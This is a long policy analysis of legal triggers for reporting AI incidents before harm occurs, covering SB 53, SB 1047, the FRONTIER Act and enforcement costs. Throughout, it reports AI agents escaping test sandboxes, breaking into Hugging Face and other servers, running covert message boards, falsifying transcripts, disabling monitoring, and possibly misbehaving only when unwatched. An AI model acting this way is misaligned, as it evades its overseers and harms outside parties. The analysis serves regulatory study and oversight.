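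Suppose an agent finds a way out of its test environment and the company closes the gap the same afternoon. A researcher who expects catastrophe to come from models escaping human control would see the first step toward it. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology might see an ordinary security flaw and conclude that the risk went down because the company found and fixed it. Each conclusion follows from its premises, and the company could not observe anything in three days that would show which premises are right.

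If a legal reporting duty depends on estimates of risk, a company could be fined for misjudging a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A cautious company would report everything, while a bold one would report nothing and could defend each decision. The agency would then learn more about each company's tolerance for legal risk than about its models. The Chamber of Progress made a version of this argument against SB 53, warning that companies might face investigation over "assumptions about what a model might enable" rather than what it had done. In September, the Chamber of Commerce's coalition wrote of the bill's whistleblower protections that researchers working on new technology may have "significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk." The point applies equally to incident reports.

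OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, while California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that it fell below the threshold. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how differently a developer and a regulator can judge the significance of the same event, even with weeks to think about it.

The objection that triggers preceding harm are speculative is largely correct for a trigger that depends on a judgment of catastrophic risk. A harm-based trigger also requires judgment, as in the European dispute over whether copied code is "serious harm to property", but that dispute is about something that has already happened.

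### Listing events in advance

A legislature can avoid asking for a forecast by naming the event that must be reported. The July version of SB 53 did this for stolen weights. A company would have had to find out whether anyone had accessed, changed or copied the weights without permission, which it could check in its logs. A trigger for unauthorized access to another organization's computers would work the same way.

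People can still disagree about whether a listed event has occurred. If an employee opens a folder of weights out of curiosity, somebody has to decide whether that was "unauthorized access." Deception is harder to establish, because a model that writes a false log entry may be hiding something or may have made a mistake. An investigation can usually narrow these questions, and a better one can narrow them further. But investigators can't currently determine how much closer the world has come to a catastrophe.

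The list does rest on a forecast, since nobody would include stolen weights without a theory of why they are dangerous. But the legislature makes that forecast once, in public, and can change the list if the theory turns out to be wrong. A company doesn't have to accept the theory to know exactly when it must report.

Gomez and colleagues cite a precedent from public health. Under World Health Organization rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that spreads among people. A new influenza is a better comparison for AI than smallpox, because doctors had centuries of evidence about what smallpox does, while nobody knows at the start how dangerous a new influenza will be. Governments must report it anyway, partly so that somebody can find out.

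Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions that together justify acting before harm:

1. The time available to intervene is short.
2. Without action, severe and irreversible harm is likely.
3. Nobody can see both the dangerous event and the harm that may follow from it.

Stolen weights clearly meet the third condition and probably the first. Whether they meet the second is debatable, because a thief might want the weights only to run a cheaper chatbot. The second condition is also stricter than a reporting duty needs, since Gomez and colleagues wrote these conditions for escalating incidents to international attention, and a confidential report to one agency could reasonably require less. But lawmakers would still have to argue about the probability of harm when drawing up the list, and the objection about competing theories applies fully to them.

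### Asking what might have happened

The Commission's 2021 wording relied on a counterfactual test of whether an event would have caused harm if something had gone differently. This works well when few steps separate the event from an accident. If two airliners pass within 50 meters of each other, it is clear that they could have collided had one been slightly off course.

The path to harm is longer for most AI events. Suppose a firewall stops an agent that is trying to reach the internet. Without the firewall, the agent would have been online, but whether it then did anything harmful would depend on its goal, what it found, and who noticed. To say that the attempt "might have led" to deaths, a company again has to forecast every later step.

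A law could keep the test usable by limiting it to one step. The test could be whether the agent would have reached an outside system if this one control had failed, not whether the attempt could have ended in a catastrophe. Engineers could often find out by running the same agent again in a sealed copy of the network with the firewall turned off. They could use the result to tell a serious attempt from a hopeless one, though it would not show how dangerous the agent was.

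Arnold and Llerena favor a test based on which events would most change people's understanding of the risk. This suits the purpose of a report, which is to tell the government something it doesn't know. It also avoids the question of whether an event increased a risk or only revealed it, since either could change what people believe.

The difficulty is that how much anyone learns from an event depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a widely used type of test environment is badly flawed. Suppose also that an escape in any given month has a 50% chance of happening if the design is flawed and a 5% chance if it is sound. After one escape, the agency should raise its estimate to

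(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

An agency that was already 95% sure of the flaw would become only slightly more confident, at about 99%, so it would learn much less from the same escape than the first agency would.

If a company had to apply this test using its own beliefs, one that fully expected its agents to escape would learn little from each escape and so have little to report, even though regulators should most want to hear from that company. If the test used the agency's beliefs, the company would have to guess them. The test is better suited to helping the agency revise the list. After a dozen similar escapes, another would teach the agency little, so it could ask for brief notices. If a model deceived its developer in a way nobody had seen before, the agency could add that to the list.

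### Three proposals from 2026

OpenAI has proposed a listed event. On August 21, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for possible serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), the company wants to define such incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also compromise that party's confidential information.

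This definition closely matches the Hugging Face breach and may be too narrow as a result. The conduct must threaten an outsider, so the definition would not naturally cover agents that took over one of OpenAI's own internal services. It would not cover stolen weights or a model that deceived its developer. It also requires a threat to confidential information, so an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading anything on them might fall outside it.

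The word "could" makes the proposal harder to interpret. It may be meant to cover failed intrusions, which would make this a pre-harm trigger. It may also cover conduct in a test that would have worked against a real company, so a successful hacking exercise might be reportable, though OpenAI presumably did not intend that. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who criticized other parts of the announcement, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

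A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress on July 23 goes further. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act would give developers 72 hours to report four kinds of incident. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, explains that three of them require no harm: unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control.

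This would in effect restore much of the July 2025 version of SB 53 and also remove the harm condition from loss of control. The commentary interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but its author is not a lawyer and wants the sponsors to define the term so that it clearly does. Without a definition, a developer could argue that it had never lost control of a model it could switch off at any moment. Because the bill would also override the state reporting laws, a narrow reading could leave weaker reporting requirements than exist now.

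Gomez and colleagues combine several types of trigger in a sequence. They designed it to decide which incidents need an international response, and an assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the framework's scope?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of weights, or loss of the developer's control?
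4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Is there irreversible harm that crosses borders?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, whether or not anyone can confirm harm. The near-miss question comes last and leads only to an alert. Listed events therefore get the strongest response, and events that need more interpretation get a weaker one. This is sensible because it allows for judgment without making every response depend on it.

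However, an assessor who must establish the cause before considering the danger may have to wait for an investigation, which is the delay that early triggers are supposed to prevent. The criteria missed the alleged ricin plot, apparently at the first question, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The order of the questions would matter less for a developer reporting on its own agents, since it usually knows that they were involved.

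Gomez and colleagues started with 27 candidate criteria and rejected intent because assessors can rarely determine it when an incident is first reported. That is a good reason to be cautious about any trigger based on deception. The fourth criterion might have helped at OpenAI, where agents misused the same internal service in May, June and July.

The evidence that the sequence works is fairly limited. Its designers tried it on ten incidents they chose themselves, and acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of the incidents differently.

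### The same four cases under each trigger

Four invented cases show how the wording changes the result. In each of them the developer has good logs and nobody is injured.

- **Stolen weights.** An intruder copies the weights of a frontier model. Six weeks later there is no sign that anyone has used them.
- **Blocked escape.** During a hacking test, an agent finds a flaw in its sealed environment and tries to reach the internet. A firewall stops it.
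- **Minor intrusion.** An agent gets out of a similar test, enters another company's server and downloads some private files. The company spends $20,000 on the cleanup.
- **Deception in training.** A model edits the logs that its developer uses to monitor it, and an engineer notices the next day. Nobody was testing for deception.

| Trigger | Stolen weights | Blocked escape | Minor intrusion | Deception in training | Must the developer make a forecast? |
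|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as passed | No | No | No | Only if it demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk | For deception |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Doubtful | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| "Might have led or might lead" to harm (Commission, 2021) | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
| Most updates understanding of risk (Arnold and Llerena) | Depends on prior beliefs | Depends on prior beliefs | Depends on prior beliefs | Depends on prior beliefs | No, but it must judge what others already know |
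| OpenAI's amendment | No | Arguable | Yes | No | Only if "could" has a broad meaning |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if escaping a test is loss of control | Yes | No |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate | Alert, if other systems share the flaw | Escalate, if control was lost | Unclear | Only for the later criteria |

*How eight triggers would treat four invented cases. The Commission's wording appears here as if it applied to general-purpose models.*

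For triggers that rely on listed events, the answer is mostly yes or no. The intrusion only "probably" meets the July 2025 text because a lawyer could dispute whether a $20,000 cleanup is damage to property. For triggers that require a forecast, the answer is "arguable" or "doubtful" in most cases, and two honest companies would likely behave differently in those cases. Stolen weights come closest to an exception under SB 1047, since under most theories of catastrophe a dangerous model is more dangerous once a thief has it.

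Triggers that precede harm are not necessarily speculative. The weight-theft trigger that California dropped from SB 53 required less guesswork than the deception trigger it kept. Anyone who opposes speculative reporting duties therefore has a reason to prefer the July version of the bill to the enacted law, at least on those two categories.

### What observation misses

Triggers based on observation have the most difficulty with the blocked escape. It is the only one of the four cases that is simply a near miss, yet none of the listed events clearly covers it. Those events are all things that have gone wrong, such as a theft or a break-in, but here the firewall worked.

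A legislature could add attempts to the list, such as "An agent tried to pass a security control that it had no permission to pass." Applying this trigger requires no forecast, and monitoring tools can detect at least some attempts. But agents may make such attempts constantly, so the list would need the one-step counterfactual or some other filter to keep the number of reports manageable.

Lists also miss dangers that involve no event. A developer might discover that its monitoring has been off for a month, with no evidence of a theft or an escape. SB 1047 might have covered this as a critical failure of controls. The threshold trigger removed from SB 53 could also have caught a danger before any event, and it would have mattered most for models that companies use internally and never release. Developers must now publish summaries of their risk assessments, but only when they deploy a model,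 and they report to the state on internal use on a schedule. However, each company would have chosen its own threshold under the removed trigger, so it could have avoided reporting by setting the threshold high.

The most serious gap in a list of reportable events is that it omits events nobody anticipated. Before 2026, few legislators would have thought of agents using a software-installation service as a message board. A trigger based on risk can, at least in principle, cover such an event. One compromise would require companies to report listed events and invite them to report anything else that worries them, without penalties for guessing wrong. A company that preferred to keep quiet could still withhold unlisted events, but it could also avoid reporting under a risk-based trigger by arguing that the risk was not catastrophic.

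Observable triggers may also change what developers train their models to do. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that if every escape leads to a report, a developer can reduce its reports by training models not to attempt escape. The developer can also end up, perhaps unintentionally, with models that attempt it only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would see either result as an improvement.

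### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach

Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because the bill offered several ways to trigger a report. The bill's text supports him. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that no user had asked them to attack, which fits "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." They also got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to be closed, which looks like a critical failure of technical controls. The bill's other two triggers fit less well, since nobody took the weights of OpenAI's models or used the agents to cause critical harm.

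SB 1047 also lacked some of the conditions that made SB 53 hard to apply. It did not require deception, and its reporting duty had no exemption for evaluations. Its damage threshold was half that of SB 53.

Besides fitting an item on the list, the incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm "demonstrably." OpenAI would have had much the same defense as under SB 53. It could have argued that the breach revealed what its agents could already do and, by leading to better safeguards, made a catastrophe less likely. Wiener could answer that agents with stolen credentials and access to another company's servers were plainly more dangerous than agents in a closed test, at least until someone stopped them. Wiener's argument is probably better, but it would not have been absurd for a developer that wanted to avoid reporting to rely on the other. New York's original wording would have made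 his case easier, since the breach was surely evidence of a risk, whether or not it added to one.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would more plausibly have covered the breach than SB 1047 would. It covered any loss of control that damaged property, however minor the damage, and the harm to the dozens of servers Hugging Face had to clean up might qualify. It would also have covered the agents' falsified transcripts as deception if their purpose was to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, without requiring proof of a link to catastrophe.

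Neither bill would have produced an earlier report of the breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on July 23, two days after the company disclosed the breach publicly. Only a report of the earlier signs could have given advance warning. SB 1047 was broad enough to cover those signs, because the agents' unauthorized internet use on May 26 could count as both autonomous behavior and a failure of controls. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to conclude that this demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Staff let the hacking test continue in June even after finding the agents' message board, so they probably would not have reached that conclusion in May.

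A trigger that named the event would have left OpenAI less to decide. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, and "loss of control" had included any escape from a test environment, OpenAI would have had to report by about May 29, more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

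## Whether a duty to report before harm can be enforced

If California's law had required companies to report agent breakouts, OpenAI would have owed the state a report in the spring, but state officials would have had no obvious way to know that one was due. People outside the railroad find out when a train derails, but if an agent leaves its test environment without hurting anybody, the only people who know may work for the company that has to report it.

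Critics can therefore argue that an early trigger would bind only companies already willing to report, and would make them look more dangerous than rivals that kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A reporting duty would have much the same effect if nobody could check compliance.

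### What silence costs a company

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company thinks the state has a 10% chance of discovering a missing report, the expected penalty for staying silent is at most $100,000. It could be much less, because the fine depends on severity, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. An earlier version of the bill had fines of up to $10 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

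European fines can be far larger. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, and a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $60 million.

A company would weigh these sums against the cost of disclosure, such as lost customers, legal fees and paused tests. Silence may only postpone that cost, since a company that gets caught pays it too, along with the fine and whatever it loses for having hidden the event. Let *C* be the cost of disclosure, *F* the fine, *q* the chance of discovery and *S* the extra loss from concealment. Silence is cheaper on average when

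*q*(*F* + *C* + *S*) < *C*

Suppose disclosure costs $5 million. The table gives the value of *S* above which reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

| Chance of discovery | $1 million fine | $10 million fine | $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $494 million | $485 million | None needed |
| 10% | $44 million | $35 million | None needed |
| 50% | $4 million | None needed | None needed |

*Extra loss from concealment that would make reporting cheaper than silence, if disclosure costs $5 million*

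With California's fine, nearly all the deterrence has to come from *S* (angry customers, lawsuits and lost trust), which the legislature doesn't control. At a 10% chance of discovery, restoring the $10 million fine would lower the required *S* by only $9 million, while raising the chance of discovery to 50% would lower it by $40 million. A fine on the European scale can deter even at a 1% chance of discovery, but only if the company expects the Commission to impose close to the maximum. The company also has to believe the event was reportable, and lawyers dispute whether the Hugging Face breach was.

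These numbers are invented, and the calculation understates the chance of catching a company that hides many events. If a company hides 20, each with an independent 10% chance of coming out, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, and investigators who find one will look for others. Many managers also obey the law without making this calculation. But a rule that depends on managers' goodwill is weakest against the companies regulators have most reason to worry about.

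### The reward for not looking

A company can also avoid reporting, without lying, by not looking for incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that checks fewer logs discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report. Anthropic found its three breakouts by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, which no law required it to do. If each discovery had carried a reporting duty and the risk of a lawsuit, its lawyers might have questioned whether to do the review.

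Companies have other reasons to look for incidents, since an agent that hijacks internal servers causes trouble for the company itself. These reasons partly offset the incentive not to look, and legislators could weaken that incentive further in several ways.

One option is to require a minimum level of monitoring. A law could make developers record every connection that leaves a test environment, for example, and have a person review each alert within a day. A company that skipped these checks would break the law even if nothing had gone wrong, and an inspector could verify the checks without knowing of any incident. But in June, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its network, and staff let the test continue. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported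 in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A monitoring rule therefore needs to cover who can switch the monitor off, as well as what it records.

Requiring companies to keep their logs would help when an event comes to light late. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the German website in September, about four months after they hijacked it. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had little left to examine. Because retention preserves the evidence, it makes eventual discovery more likely and staying silent riskier for the company. However, someone still has to request the logs and interpret them. METR's investigators had more material than they could read themselves, and the agents had falsified some of it.

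A "should have known" standard would start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the event. New York's reasonable-belief test is less strict because it considers only the facts a developer has learned. Under the stricter standard, OpenAI could not have excused a late report by saying its leaders were unaware of the agents' message board, because a careful company would have combined what its teams had seen. One weakness of the standard is that hindsight can make warnings seem more obvious than they were. A strange note in a software service probably looked like a curiosity in May, but it looked like an obvious warning after the servers at Hugging Face were attacked. Courts also often judge care by what others in the industry do, so if every developer monitors badly, bad monitoring could pass as reasonable. The standard would work better alongside a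 monitoring rule that gave courts a definite benchmark.

The remaining proposal is to limit the use of reports as evidence of fault. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and federal rules bar the Federal Aviation Administration from using those reports to punish them, except where the reports concern accidents or crimes. For AI, such a rule would lower *C*, the cost of disclosure, giving companies more reason to be honest without raising fines. But if the protection covered the underlying facts, a reckless company could file a report and prevent the people it had hurt from using its logs as evidence. If it covered only the report itself, plaintiffs could still demand the logs, and the company's lawyers might advise silence anyway.

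Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to anonymize and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. That would suit an agency trying to learn how common breakouts are, but it would be much less useful for warning a particular victim or finding out whether a particular company had stopped reporting.

### Outsiders who might notice

The chance of discovery depends on how many people outside the company could learn of an event. When agents break out, those people include the owners of the systems the agents enter. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits are suing five AI developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's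 vote counts.

A law could let such organizations report directly to the agency that receives developers' reports, so that the agency could compare the two sets of reports. If a university reported an intrusion that no developer had mentioned, the agency would know where to start investigating. But victims can't be relied on to notice. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, while the three organizations that Claude entered did not. A police department can't tell from a false tip alone that an AI agent wrote it. And when a model deceives its developer during training, there is no outside victim to report it.

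Outside evaluators can see inside a company, but usually on the company's terms. OpenAI, for example, invited METR in and set the scope of its work. An evaluator that embarrasses one client may also find it harder to get the next. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, the law doesn't protect evaluation firms from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation.

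An auditor with a legal right of access would depend less on a developer's invitation, and could check a random sample of the developer's internal security alerts to see whether the reportable ones had reached the state. This works well for triggers that name an event, because the auditor can compare the log with a list of reportable events, but when a trigger is based on catastrophic risk, the developer can defend almost any omission as a difference of opinion. Auditors also see only the records a company has kept, and if the company chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient. California dropped a reference to third-party audits from SB 53 before it passed, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

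### What employees can safely report

Employees know the most, and a single engineer willing to report could raise the chance of discovery more than any fine. LawAI explains that SB 53 protects them in two ways. Any employee may tell the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may also report a danger that breaks no law, and it must be a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. In both cases the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

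The law protects an employee in the right role who reports a catastrophic danger before it has hurt anyone, though the San Francisco Public Press describes it as giving no protection before harm occurs. The outlet is right that the threshold for protection is high. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told it that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. LawAI also expects the difficulty of calculating the risk to discourage people from reporting. By contrast, the federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads that the San Francisco Public Press examined protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

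SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of the law. Whistleblowers can also sue for damages, which may deter a large company more than the fine does. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended limits on who is protected. Gandhi argued that protecting too many people might lead to more misuse of the protections, and that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

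An earlier reporting trigger would also protect more whistleblowers, even if the legislature left the whistleblower rules alone. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had told the attorney general in June about the agents' message board. OpenAI had no duty to report it, so the engineer would not have been reporting a violation of SB 53's incident rule. To be protected for reporting a danger instead, the engineer would have needed a qualifying job and good reason to believe that the message board pointed to a specific, catastrophic danger. If the law had required companies to report unauthorized internet access by agents, OpenAI would have broken it by staying silent, and any employee covered by California law would have been protected for reporting that violation.

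In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely safety staff can talk to outsiders. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

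The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them with people at other companies. They also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

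The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee can break a fair confidentiality policy with good intentions, and a company can also use such a policy as a pretext for dismissal. In neither account, as Chan reports them, did the researchers go to a regulator. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. METR is not among these, so the new whistleblower rules probably would not cover what Korbak told it, even if his account is complete. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees who deal with evaluators will likely be more careful after them. A state that relies on outside evaluators to discover unreported events could protect employees who speak to them in good faith.

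### What California could sue over

California acted against OpenAI even though its officials had decided that no report was due. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16.

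The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

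No court has yet tested these allegations. The unfair competition claim looks like the stronger of the two, because the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. He does have to show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive. The early signs in May and June help him, since OpenAI has acknowledged them. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the investigation began with an alert on OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face then confirmed the connection.

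The nuisance claim is more ambitious. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can answer that its agents attacked one company and that the attack is over. Bonta argues that other attacks have come to light and that a future loss of control could put any product connected to the internet at risk. The court may therefore have to decide whether a danger can count as a nuisance before most of the people it threatens are harmed. Legislators face a similar question when they choose a reporting trigger.

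Civil penalties alone would not deter OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading assurance, they could owe billions. If SB 53 had required a report of each loss of control and OpenAI had filed none, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million.

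The figure of 80 also shows how much the state depends on the company it is suing. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the state's investigations, while OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. A subpoena is powerful once officials know what to ask for, and a duty to report each escape would have given them a list with dates before they asked anything.

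Part of Bonta's case also rests on what OpenAI chose to publish. He cites its October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. Limits on using mandatory reports as evidence would ease that worry, but the state would still need access to the underlying records, because it could hardly bring a case like this one without them.

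SB 53 does have a provision that outsiders can help enforce before anyone is hurt. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised in its framework to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control, and that its major releases since then had come without these tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. The Midas Project could make its accusation by reading public documents, but nobody can find an unreported breakout that way.

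### Whether harm makes enforcement easier

Defenders of harm-based triggers can rightly point out that a death or injury is hard to hide, and that police and relatives who sue can obtain documents. But this helps only if somebody suspects that an AI system was involved. If a hospital's computers fail and a patient dies, investigators may find traces of an intruder without learning that it was an agent from a developer's test. In July, Hugging Face found such traces but did not learn their source until OpenAI searched its own agents' files.

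Harm also gives a company more to hide. Suppose that admitting responsibility for a death would cost a developer $500 million, and that investigators have a 50% chance of tracing the death to its model. By the earlier formula, with a $1 million fine, silence remains cheaper unless the company would lose a further $499 million if its concealment were discovered, compared with $44 million for the harmless breakout with a 10% chance of discovery. If investigators trace 95% of such deaths, the $499 million falls to about $25 million. Harm-based duties are therefore easier to enforce where the cause is easy to establish, as when a company's robot injures a worker in front of witnesses. They may be harder to enforce for the accidents this dispute is mostly about, in which the harm happens far from the developer.

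In those cases, an investigator needs the same logs, auditors and cooperative employees that would reveal a breakout before anyone was hurt. A state that chose a harm-based trigger and so left these sources out of its law would struggle to enforce that trigger too.

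## What reporting before harm costs, and when it is worth it

Logs, auditors and protected employees make a reporting duty easier to enforce, but they cost money, and so do the reports. An earlier trigger usually costs more than a later one because close calls are more common than injuries. Whether the extra reports are worth the money depends mostly on their number and what they prevent, and people know much more about their number.

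### Who pays, and for what

If a report takes 100 hours of engineers' and lawyers' time at $400 an hour, it costs $40,000. Most of those hours go into finding out what happened. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information a disclosure law would ask for, so sharing it costs them comparatively little. This argument is convincing for a serious breach, since OpenAI would have reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face without any law, but less so for a blocked escape that an engineer would otherwise fix in ten minutes, because the reporting requirement creates nearly all the work.

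Legal review adds to the cost of reporting. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident, so lawyers will want to read every draft. In the United States, a company might also argue that the duty to report compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a mandate if it requires uncontroversial facts and isn't unduly burdensome. A duty to report that an agent reached the internet fits that description better than a duty to give an opinion about catastrophic risk.

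A developer may also have to describe the same event to California, New York, two agencies in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. Unlike most other ways to reduce reporting work, a shared form would not delay any warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a working example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center. It takes reports of pollution, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency.

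The agency has to pay people to read the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) will need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. They think the benefits likely far exceed the cost. CISA's program covers companies throughout the country's critical infrastructure, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an AI agency should need much less money unless each developer files thousands of reports.

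Reports can also leak. A collection of reports on successful escapes from the leading companies' test environments would interest both hackers and competitors. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing only general descriptions of a risk and giving the details of a flaw first to people who can fix it. They think companies can share trade secrets with a government at little risk if the government keeps them secure, though a small state office might not manage that. But an agency does not need every detail. To warn other developers in May, it would have needed to know only that agents could reach the internet through a software-installation service, not the code the agents used.

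The people who understand a breach are usually the ones trying to stop it, and a reporting deadline takes them away from that work. This made it reasonable for the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition to ask lawmakers for more time to investigate. But the pressure on OpenAI's responders was brief. They found the takeover of an internal service on July 5, and the company restarted its hacking tests on July 7, so a report due on July 8 would hardly have delayed the emergency work.

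A reporting duty can also discourage monitoring and rigorous testing, as Arnold and Llerena warn, and this effect is harder to put in dollars. The danger is greatest for tests that try to make a model misbehave, because they produce the most events to report.

### How many reports there would be

The number of possible reports is already very large. In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources described agents that escaped test environments, hijacked websites, created message boards and tried to get past monitors. Some attempts failed, and most cases were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some cases came from tests in which the companies deliberately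 tried to make models misbehave. The sources expected the total to grow.

The same article reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of Anthropic's experiments. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 attempts. But these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary tests, let alone ordinary use. If a law required a report for every attempt in every test, the developer that ran the most demanding experiments would file the most reports.

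A narrower definition gives a much lower count. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in its past test runs amount to about two in every 100,000 runs. The rates are not strictly comparable because the models and tests were different, but most of the gap between 1,500 and two comes from what counts as an event. The figure of two is also a minimum, because Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It came across those transcripts while preparing material for METR.

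The count also depends on whether several runs are treated as one event. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026), the three intrusions involved six runs. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a law requiring a report for each agent would have produced about 700 reports of one breach.

Other industries don't provide a reliable ratio of close calls to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. The paper also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This estimate deserves the same caution as Heinrich's ratio for factory accidents, which also used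 the figure 300.

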